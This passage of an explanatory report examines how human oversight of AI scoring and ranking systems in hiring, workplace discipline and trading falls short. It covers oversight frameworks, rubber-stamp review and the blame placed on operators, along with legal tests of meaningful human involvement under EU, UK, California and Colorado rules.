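# Insufficient human oversight of AI systems in workplaces and markets: what it means and how it is measured

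## What human oversight is and when there is too little of it

Human oversight of an AI system means deliberate monitoring by people who can intervene to reduce the harm the system may do. People may review the system's outputs before or after they take effect. For example, a recruiter reads the top of a list of two hundred applicants ranked by software and approves twenty for interview before the ranking takes effect. A trader monitors an algorithm that sends orders to an exchange, often several in the time it takes to read one line. The trader sees most orders after they take effect, but can cancel any that are still open. Both employers are deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, and both can truthfully claim that a person oversees it. However, an applicant or a regulator learns very little from that claim about whether the person would catch a mistake.

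In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science seminar centre in Germany, to work out what "human oversight" should cover. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the framework that followed, defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. A colleague who happens to notice an odd ranking is useful, but oversight is deliberate, so the organisation must assign someone to the job and train them for it.

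Under the same definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues list three ways to achieve this, from easiest to hardest. First, the person can take over when the system fails, as the trader does by cancelling orders and trading by hand. Second, the person can spot individual errors, as a recruiter does by moving a wrongly ranked applicant back up the list. Third, the person and the system together can do better than either would alone, which requires the reviewer (the person who checks individual outputs) to correct wrong outputs and leave correct ones unchanged.

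### The task and the oversight of the task

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who do the job with it and the rules of their workplace. The oversight layer contains the people who watch over the task layer, along with their tools and working conditions.

Their hiring example illustrates the split. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a scoring module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The system's known weakness is transcription. Poor audio causes errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite, which is part of the task. As oversight, the same manager must also judge whether each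 applicant's score should be used at all. One person can do both because the layers describe roles.

Oversight itself then divides into three layers, according to what people watch and how quickly they act:

| Layer | In the hiring example | On a trading desk (by analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The manager sees a warning about audio quality or transcription errors, ignores the score and assesses the applicant unaided | The trader sees unusual orders and cancels them |
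| Systemic | A technician follows scores across groups of applicants over time and can stop the scoring module | Developers and risk staff study weeks of orders and change the algorithm |
| Compliance | Officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness problem and can also stop the module | Officers check the trading against market rules |

The division matters because each overseer misses different problems. A manager who reads applicants one at a time has almost no chance of noticing that a whole group scores low, while a technician who looks at averages will not notice that one candidate's microphone failed. When the Dagstuhl participants documented the hiring case, they also found a risk in dividing the work, since two officially appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

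Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight more narrowly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They allow that the person overseeing a system may also monitor its performance or make engineering decisions, but they do not count those tasks as oversight. The wider definition is more practical for workplaces and markets, since discrimination in hiring often becomes visible only when many decisions are examined together.

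### In, on and over the loop

Much of the policy debate uses different terms, which describe the person's role in the system's decisions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that gives the usual distinction. A human *in the loop* approves the system's output, while a human *on the loop* monitors the process and can step in. The recruiter is in the loop because nobody gets an interview until the recruiter approves the list. The trader is on the loop because the orders go out unless the trader stops them.

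The meaning of *over the loop* is less settled. Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a company glossary, uses it for the person who defines the framework within which the system operates. In that sense, the head of recruitment who decides that the software may rank applicants but never reject them is over the loop, and so is the manager who limits the size of the orders an algorithm may send. In the 2020 edition of its model AI governance framework, Singapore's data protection authority, the PDPC, instead used the phrase for a supervisory role, close to what others call *on the loop*. The term could have either meaning in a policy.

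Nobody can approve orders one by one when an algorithm sends them faster than a person can read, so a fast trading desk has to rely on limits set beforehand and on a person who can halt the system. Yet the UK's Financial Conduct Authority still calls a human in the loop essential in *Composing the future*, arguing that a machine may not recognise conduct that an analyst would know to be deceptive. Industry participants, meanwhile, have told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model is breaking down as firms use more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). The two positions may conflict less than they appear to, because a person with the power to stop the system can remain necessary even when nobody can approve every output.

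The labels describe a person's position in the process, not how well that person oversees the system. A recruiter in the loop who approves the list in one minute may prevent less harm than a trader on the loop who halts a faulty algorithm once a year.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only if they know what is going on, have the power to change it, have self-control, and have intentions that fit the role.

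Knowledge, which they call epistemic access, covers the state of the system, the risks it poses, the ways of intervening and the likely effects of each. It only needs to be good enough for the purpose. A recruiter lacks this knowledge if they see "41 percent" beside a name and cannot tell that the software transcribed half the answers incorrectly. A trader lacks it if their screen shows profit and loss but not the number of outstanding orders. Either may be attentive and skilled and still see no reason to object.

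Causal power means that the person's action makes a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely ignores the reviewer's objections. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a case close to this in Poland's public employment offices between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. A person can also lack causal power because there is too little time to act, as when a trader has only a fraction of a second to cancel an order.

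Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that a person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Someone badly short of sleep may be unable to do this, as may a healthy person in a badly designed job. Their example is supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A trader in the sixth quiet hour of monitoring an algorithm is in much the same position. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily or to miss what it fails to flag, is partly a problem of self-control. When a system has been right for months, people quite reasonably start attending to other things, and they are still in that habit when the system goes wrong.

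The last condition is that the person wants to reduce the risk. Some people may fail this condition out of malice, but competing incentives are probably a more common reason. For example, a hiring manager may have to guard against unfair rankings while answering to a boss for inviting only the strongest candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and the manager may favor the one the boss enforces. Similarly, a reviewer who must file a report after every override but never after an approval has a reason to approve.

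The EDPS also describes a large-scale example, Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019 the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, in the EDPS's account, had in theory the power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for volume, and many staff passed the notices through without proper review.

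These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not from an experiment, and words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different degrees of knowledge and power. The lawyers at Dagstuhl similarly concluded that legal criteria alone cannot settle how much oversight is enough, and that someone has to make a value judgment.

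### Presence, power and effect

People who discuss oversight often treat three questions as one: whether a person was present, whether that person could have changed the outcome, and whether their presence reduced harm.

An approval log with the recruiter's name in it is enough to answer the first question, and organisations are tempted to use it to answer the other two as well. The second is harder, because to change an outcome a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, reach a judgment that does not just repeat the system's, and intervene while it can still make a difference. Other people need a record of those steps to check that they happened. In the recruiter's case, this means asking whether an applicant ranked 150th could have reached the interview list, and whether anything on the screen would have given the recruiter a reason to put them there.

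A human reviewer can make real decisions without reducing harm. Even with time, information and full authority, the recruiter does not reduce harm if they promote weak applicants about as often as they rescue strong ones. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who trust a system too little override accurate outputs, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

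Researchers use the terms "meaningful" and "effective" inconsistently. Sterz and colleagues treat them as synonyms and call a person effective if they meet four conditions. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm falls. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when the person's role is substantive rather than symbolic, and effective when outcomes improve. This distinction fairly closely matches the one between the second and third questions.

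Even with a reviewer present, oversight is insufficient when the reviewer could not have changed the outcome, or could have but harm did not fall. A reviewer who lacks power or knowledge needs more time, better information or a manager who tolerates objections. If the reviewer has all of these and harm still does not fall, the deployer has to reconsider who reviews the cases, how the cases reach them, or whether a person should be checking this output at all. One missed error does not prove either failure, since good reviewers miss things too. Determining whether review reduces harm, in particular, requires comparing many cases with and without the reviewer.

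### The empty check and the person who takes the blame

Nominal review, or rubber-stamping, is review that exists on paper but has little or no effect on outcomes. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls the resulting arrangement quasi-automation, in which a person serves as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated decision process. One of Wagner's cases is a border officer who receives a computer-generated suggestion to search a passenger. EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide about a traveller. The police also use the searches to test how good the system's predictions are, so an officer who skipped one would spoil the test. Officers may ignore the suggestion in theory, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, though this view is based partly on conversations with people who know the field.

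Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer may have little time, few qualifications for the task, little support, incomplete information, or a great deal of personal liability. The reviewer may also have to adapt to the system, or hardly ever disagree with it. Wagner includes liability, which ought to make people careful, because an organisation that places it on someone with little control may want that person there mainly to take the blame. Organisations also have a legal motive for adding a token human, since some rules apply only to fully automated decisions and the human's presence can take a system outside them.

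These signs have no set thresholds, and some are stronger than others. Rare disagreement is the weakest, because reviewers should agree with a very accurate system nearly all the time. Spending twelve seconds on each decision is stronger evidence of too little oversight.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator takes the blame after an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

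Elish argues that blame can be built into the structure of a system, and does not come only from people looking for a scapegoat. For example, an aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly for certification as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident arises from the handover itself, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. Elish argues that the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people, arose in this way.

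The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case because the safety driver did fail, though an operator who is at fault can still take more than a fair share of the blame. The EDPS reports that she was watching a television show on her phone. But the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

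Elish writes more about how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States, than about legal liability, but notes that courts have consistently treated the pilot as ultimately liable for an aircraft. The argument fits closely with the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have enough knowledge, power and self-control. A person in a moral crumple zone is blamed despite lacking one of these. A recruiter with two hundred names, ten minutes and an unexplained score could easily end up in that position if a rejected applicant complains and the employer points to the recruiter's approval. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, so the law should consider how well a given arrangement can work before assigning responsibility.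 In UK markets, the FCA already holds that responsibility for AI models and their behaviour must rest with firms.

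## Legal tests of whether a person took part in a decision at work

Several laws give workers and job applicants extra rights when software makes an important decision about them. They may be entitled to know that the employer used an automated system, to learn how it affected the result, and to have a person reconsider the decision. Under many of these laws, the rights depend on how much a human contributed. If a person counts as having taken part, the rules on automated decisions no longer apply, but ordinary data protection and discrimination law still does.

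If a legal test counts nominal review as taking part in a decision, employers have a motive to add a token human. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants and places 180 below the cutoff for an interview. If nobody looks at the list, the employer may have to notify all 180 and give a human review to any who request one. If a recruiter clicks "approve" and the click counts as taking part, the employer has neither duty.

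Regulators have tried to define involvement so that a click alone is not enough. Their tests differ in what the person must do and what the employer must prove.

### The European Union: more than a token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a specific law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

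The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid. The EU's data protection authorities therefore wrote, in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight of the decision has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's results without any actual influence on them does not count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record, in their assessment of the privacy risks, how far a human is involved and at what stage.

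These criteria rule out one-click approval but leave many other cases unclear. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and give regulators no way to distinguish a reviewer who agreed after thinking from one who simply agreed. The Dutch data protection authority tried to give organisations more guidance in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It warns that the complexity of machine learning can make it hard to explain how an algorithm reached its result, which is a problem for the people affected. It also concedes that human decision-making is not always better or more transparent. But it adds that the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suitable an algorithm may be. On that view, some hiring decisions may be unsuitable for automation however carefully someone reviews them.

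In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by dividing the process between them. The German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied a credit score, and a bank had refused a loan. SCHUFA could argue that the bank made the decision, while the bank could argue that its decision was not automated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned lending, but the reasoning could extend to a company that sells job applicants' scores to employers. The court did not specify how strong the reliance must be, so two employers who buy the same score could be in different legal positions depending on how their managers use it.

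### The United Kingdom: influence before the decision applies

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then changed its rules on solely automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

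The Act also made fully automated decisions easier to use. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. For a British employer, the definition therefore mostly determines whether it must give applicants these safeguards, and less often whether it may use the software at all.

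The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains how it applies the test in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person is meaningfully involved if they have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A person who directly applies the system's result without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

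A later appeal does not change whether the original decision was automated, though it may well be one of the safeguards the law requires. If an employer automatically rejects an applicant on Monday and a manager hears the applicant's appeal on Friday, Monday's decision was still automated.

The ICO also found that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed their staff were meaningfully involved. The evidence it saw indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. These employers may have been mistaken rather than trying to evade the law. A firm can believe that its recruiters decide because their job descriptions require it, without ever checking whether they do.

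### California: a three-part test

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations apply to automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas that include employment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the chain of definitions. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they meet all of these conditions:

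1. They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer who reads the whole application but does not know what a score of "41 percent" means fails the first condition. One who understands the score and may overrule it but looks at nothing else fails the second. One who meets both conditions but needs a director's permission to depart from the ranking probably fails the third. As Zweifel-Keegan describes it, the test has no express requirement about time, but a reviewer can hardly analyse an application in ten seconds.

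If the reviewer passes the test, the system falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business has to tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how the system produced its output and how the business used it, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring tool that they use only to assess whether someone can do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer with such a tool therefore has less to gain from nominal review, though it could still avoid the duties to notify and explain.

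The rules also leave out many smaller employers. They cover a business only if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. New York City's hiring-tool law has a broadly similar test for human involvement, covering tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion.

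### Colorado: a presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's law covers many more systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology whose output an organisation uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person, if that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options. The law exempts incidental and clerical uses, as well as tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. It applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

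Under this definition, the law can still cover the software when a recruiter takes a full part in the decision, because the recruiter and the score can both influence the result. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the US securities industry, objected that the Act did not distinguish a wholly automated process from one in which a reviewer meaningfully considers the output and can override it. It asked the state to adopt a standard of meaningful human involvement, which would have brought Colorado closer to California.

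The Colorado attorney general's draft rules use a presumption to determine whether a score influenced a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions in August, both of which presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the employer rebut the presumption. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the versions differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and Standard 2 looked easier for employers to satisfy. The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

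The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. The state presumes that an output materially influenced a hiring decision if the system produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about the person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this, an employer can offer evidence that:

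- the person who decided independently examined substantial information besides the system's output;
- they had a reasonable amount of time for this;
- their role allowed them to carry out a review of their own;
- they had expertise in the subject;
- the employer's decision departed from the output.

The first four items closely match the information, time, power and skill a reviewer needs to change an outcome, but incentives are missing. An employer that discourages overrides, as some managers in Poland's employment offices did, could still satisfy the item on power by showing a written policy that grants reviewers authority.

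The last item is evidence about the result rather than the reviewer. A departure from the system's output shows that the employer did not simply follow it in that case, but the system may still have influenced the decision. For example, a manager may reject the top-ranked applicant and hire the second after reading only the top five applications. Employers might also be tempted to have reviewers override the output occasionally just to create a record of departures. The review would still be nominal, and the arbitrary overrides would harm any affected applicants whom the system had assessed correctly.

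The practical difficulty for most employers is probably a lack of records. Staney, who writes about recruiting after 20 years in the industry, cannot recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, though companies measured how fast they did it. Interview notes and reasons the manager wrote down at the time would help an employer much more than a statement made months later that the manager always reads everything.

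### What follows if the presumption stands

If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, the software is covered and the applicant gains several rights. The employer must have given notice that it uses the system. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must also describe in plain language what role the system played. An early draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, gave the example of an employer telling a rejected candidate that it weighted an automated score equally with the scores given by the employees who interviewed them.

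That example also shows why an interview does not by itself establish whether a person influenced the decision. If an employer adds up the scores, each interviewer can judge the candidate carefully and independently while nobody considers whether the automated score is right, so any error in that score is included in the total.

The rejected applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly defined in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, be trained for the review and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the main factors behind it. Under the adopted rules, Staney reports, the employer must confirm a request within 10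 days and complete the review within 45 days, and AI may not assist in the review.

The requirement not to default to the output directly prohibits rubber-stamping, but it is also the hardest to verify. A reviewer who upholds a rejection may have examined the evidence and agreed, or may have defaulted to the output, and the applicant gets the same letter either way. The statute also requires employers to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer with 180 rejected applicants could argue that it cannot afford 180 thorough reviews.

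The rights also depend on the employer's own initial assessment. If the employer concludes that its managers' work would rebut the presumption, it may treat the software as outside the law and send no notices. A rejected applicant would then have little reason to suspect that a score existed. Employers must keep records of their compliance for three years, so an investigator could later test the employer's conclusion, but only if something prompts an investigation.

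Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives applicants no new right to sue. Businesses have 60 days to cure a violation. The presumption helps determine whether the Act covers a system, but does not establish that an employer discriminated against anyone.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the law

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of 3 December 2026, according to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final, and a court order had put enforcement on hold.

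The order comes from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. KPA, a workplace compliance company, dates the order to 27 April 2026, shortly before the legislature replaced the law. The governor signed the replacement in May, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

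Accounts differ on what the order means now. KPA says the litigation no longer has an immediate practical effect because the new Act replaced the law entirely. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, treats enforcement of the new Act as suspended, as does Staney, who says the pause will end two weeks after the judge rules. The second reading is more recent and more convenient for employers. None of these sources suggests that the court has struck down the new Act or changed its starting date, so an employer that waits for the ruling may have no records of how its managers made decisions in the meantime.

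### One manager under three laws

An example in the adopted Colorado rules is useful for comparing the tests. In it, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. Many people would call this good practice.

Under the GDPR, the decision is probably not solely automated, because the manager has seen the relevant evidence and, assuming they have the authority and competence to choose someone else, their involvement is more than a token gesture. The answer could change if the manager interviews candidates as a courtesy and then hires whoever scored highest. The employer then draws strongly on the score, and under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, Article 22 might apply to the score itself.

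In California, the test depends on whether the manager understands the score, as well as on the interviews. If the manager can interpret the score, analyses it along with the other evidence and has authority over the final decision, the rules do not cover the system. If the vendor never explained what the score measures, the manager could fail the test despite having interviewed every candidate carefully. That result is sensible if the manager relies on the score, but strange if they barely look at it.

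Colorado's rules presume that the score influenced the decision if the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the manager's review. The same manager who falls outside California's rules is therefore covered by Colorado's until the employer provides that evidence.

Small changes to the process can alter the result:

| What the manager does | GDPR | California | Colorado |
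|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews everyone, reviews work samples and sees the scores | Probably not solely automated | Outside the rules if the manager meets all three conditions | Influence presumed, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence |
| Hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else | Solely automated in substance | Covered, because the manager analysed nothing else | Influence presumed, with nothing to rebut it |
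| Interviews only the top 20 of 200 on the list | Probably solely automated for the other 180 | Probably covered for the other 180 | The ranking affected the outcome for the other 180 |

*The last row, and the answers for the GDPR and California, apply the tests described above. No court or regulator has ruled on these exact facts.*

The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice, and employers can easily misjudge it. The manager may conduct twenty excellent interviews and reach a real decision about each person, but no human took part in the decisions about the other 180 applicants. Evidence about the interviews does not help the employer with those decisions.

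### Is agreeing with a score evidence of following it?

Business groups objected to the presumption while Colorado was drafting it. In the October version, the state presumed that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argued on the Chamber's behalf that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. This happens more often as the software improves, so the rule would penalise accuracy. The Chamber added that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if it did not protect them.

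A single decision that matches the software's is weak evidence that a manager copied it. Suppose a manager who never sees the scores would agree with the software on 80 of 100 applicants, while a manager who copies it agrees on all 100. If an observer initially thinks the manager is equally likely to be independent or copying, one match raises the probability of copying only from 50 to about 56 percent. The 20 applicants on whom an independent manager would have disagreed are much more informative, but nobody knows in advance who they are.

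The Chamber's example of a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion does not necessarily defeat the presumption, because a presumption determines who has to produce evidence. The employer knows how long the manager spent, what else they read and whether they could overrule the score, and the applicant usually doesn't. If applicants or the state had to prove influence first, they would need records that only the employer holds, and it would be in the employer's interest to keep none. A reviewer who did reach the conclusion independently should be able to show some sign of it.

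The objection is more persuasive for honest employers who keep poor records. A manager at a small company may interview someone thoroughly, write nothing down and be unable to prove it a year later. The presumption in effect requires that employer to keep records, which adds costs. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

Civil-society groups worried more that companies would escape the law too easily than that it would catch careful reviewers by mistake. In joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, the privacy organisation EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

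The two sides are weighing different errors. If the presumption is too broad, some employers send notices and offer reviews that they did not strictly owe. A presumption that is too narrow lets some applicants lose a job to a faulty score without ever learning about the score. The first error creates expense and paperwork, but the second can go undetected indefinitely, which is a fairly good reason to put the burden on employers.

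The final text appears to have met the Chamber's objection in part. The August draft had the same condition that the output match the outcome, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* noted that a recruiter who hired from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption. In the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, the presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, not on whether the decision matched it, and a mismatch is now evidence for the employer. However, the presumption now also covers a manager who saw the score and rejected it, at least until the employer points to the mismatch.

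An employer that wants to avoid a dispute over whether its managers took part in a decision could have them record their own judgment before they see the AI system's score. The score could still influence the final decision, but comparing that decision with the record would show any change the managers made after seeing the score.

### Duties that remain when a person decides

The tests described so far determine whether special rules apply. Other laws regulate the oversight itself, and an employer cannot avoid them just by showing that a human was involved.

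The most detailed legal test is in the EU's AI Act, which classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. These include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring workers, and allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. In guidance on the Act, the European Commission gives the example of a system that scores applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks them for interviews. The system is high-risk, even if a person then invites the applicants manually, because it performs core evaluative functions and materially influences the decision.

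Article 14 applies to the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
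- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 applies to deployers, which include employers that use an AI system at work. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

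The two articles depend on each other. An override button is useless to recruiters whose employer gives them five seconds per applicant, and even a whole afternoon would not help them if the developer's screen hides the error. The Act also requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and a person who is aware of it can still give in to it.

Unlike the tests of involvement, Article 14 links oversight to a result, the reduction of risk. But it does not set a required rate of detected errors, and proving that a workplace complies could be difficult. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that already fall under EU safety law.

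The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems and must evaluate their effects at least every two years. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and request a review, and the platform must answer that request within two weeks.

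The directive also requires that overseers have the authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise punishing them for doing their job. None of the tests of involvement directly addresses the risk of such punishment. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and its effect on a given platform will depend largely on how they have done so. Before the directive applied, Uber and Ola drivers had to rely on Article 22 to challenge automated decisions in the Dutch courts.

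Even when a rule requires a human to make a decision, that person may merely sign it. California's SB 947 addresses this by requiring employers, from 1 July 2027, to have corroborating evidence before they discipline or dismiss a worker based on an automated system's output.

Suppose warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for 50 minutes. A manager with full authority could read the report, believe it and dismiss the worker, and that would arguably be a real decision. A corroboration requirement would make the manager look for supporting evidence, such as a supervisor's account or the record of completed orders, and the manager might then discover that the scanner was broken. The evidence has to come from outside the system, because a second report based on the same scanner data would repeat the mistake.

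## Hiring, discipline and dismissal with nominal review

The warehouse manager who receives the report of 50 idle minutes joins the decision near its end. Software has already timed the worker's scans, compared the gap between them with a limit, and flagged this worker out of several hundred. It may also have drafted the warning. The manager can confirm the warning or, in some workplaces, let it take effect by doing nothing.

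Many automated decisions about workers follow roughly this path, and human review can fail at several points along it. The reviewer may never see the case, or the decision may take effect unless they object. They may have only the system's own evidence, or hear about the case only after the worker has lost a week's income. Regulators, courts and journalists have documented each of these problems, mostly at large companies. Some of the software was as simple as a timer or a list of fraud rules, so review can fail even when the system is easy to understand.

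### Applicants nobody looks at

Employers buy screening software largely so that managers don't have to read every application. The managers then work down a sorted list, and the people at the bottom are rejected without anyone considering the decision. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) documents this pattern among British employers.

Employers generally told the regulator, the ICO, that they required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people who had scored low. In its case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green and shows the manager the applicant's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but starts with the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the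 red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

This one-sided review can correct only one type of mistake. Suppose 40 of 200 applicants are suitable. The software marks 50 people green, including 30 of the suitable ones, and marks the other 150 red. A careful manager reads all 50 green applications, rejects the 20 unsuitable people and interviews the rest. The manager does not read the red applications, which include those of the other 10 suitable people.

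This manager's review did not improve the chances of the ten suitable applicants who were rated red. The manager's record still looks excellent, because they overrode the software in 20 of the 50 cases they read and everyone they interviewed was suitable. The employer will probably never find out about the ten, because it does not see how well rejected people would have done the job.

Reading the 150 red applications at four minutes each would take ten hours, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. The ICO nevertheless expects an employer that relies on human involvement to provide it for every candidate. In its example of proper review, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, with CVs and other information to hand, before deciding on each person. The ICO does not count managers' or psychologists' help in designing the scoring model as human involvement,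 because it came long before any of the candidates applied.

The findings come from more than 30 employers that spoke to the ICO voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). They are good evidence that the practice exists but do not show how common it is. Employers that volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator may well be more careful than average. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

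### Warnings that go out unless someone objects

In discipline, the manager may see the right case and still play little part in deciding it, because the system has already set what happens if the manager does nothing.

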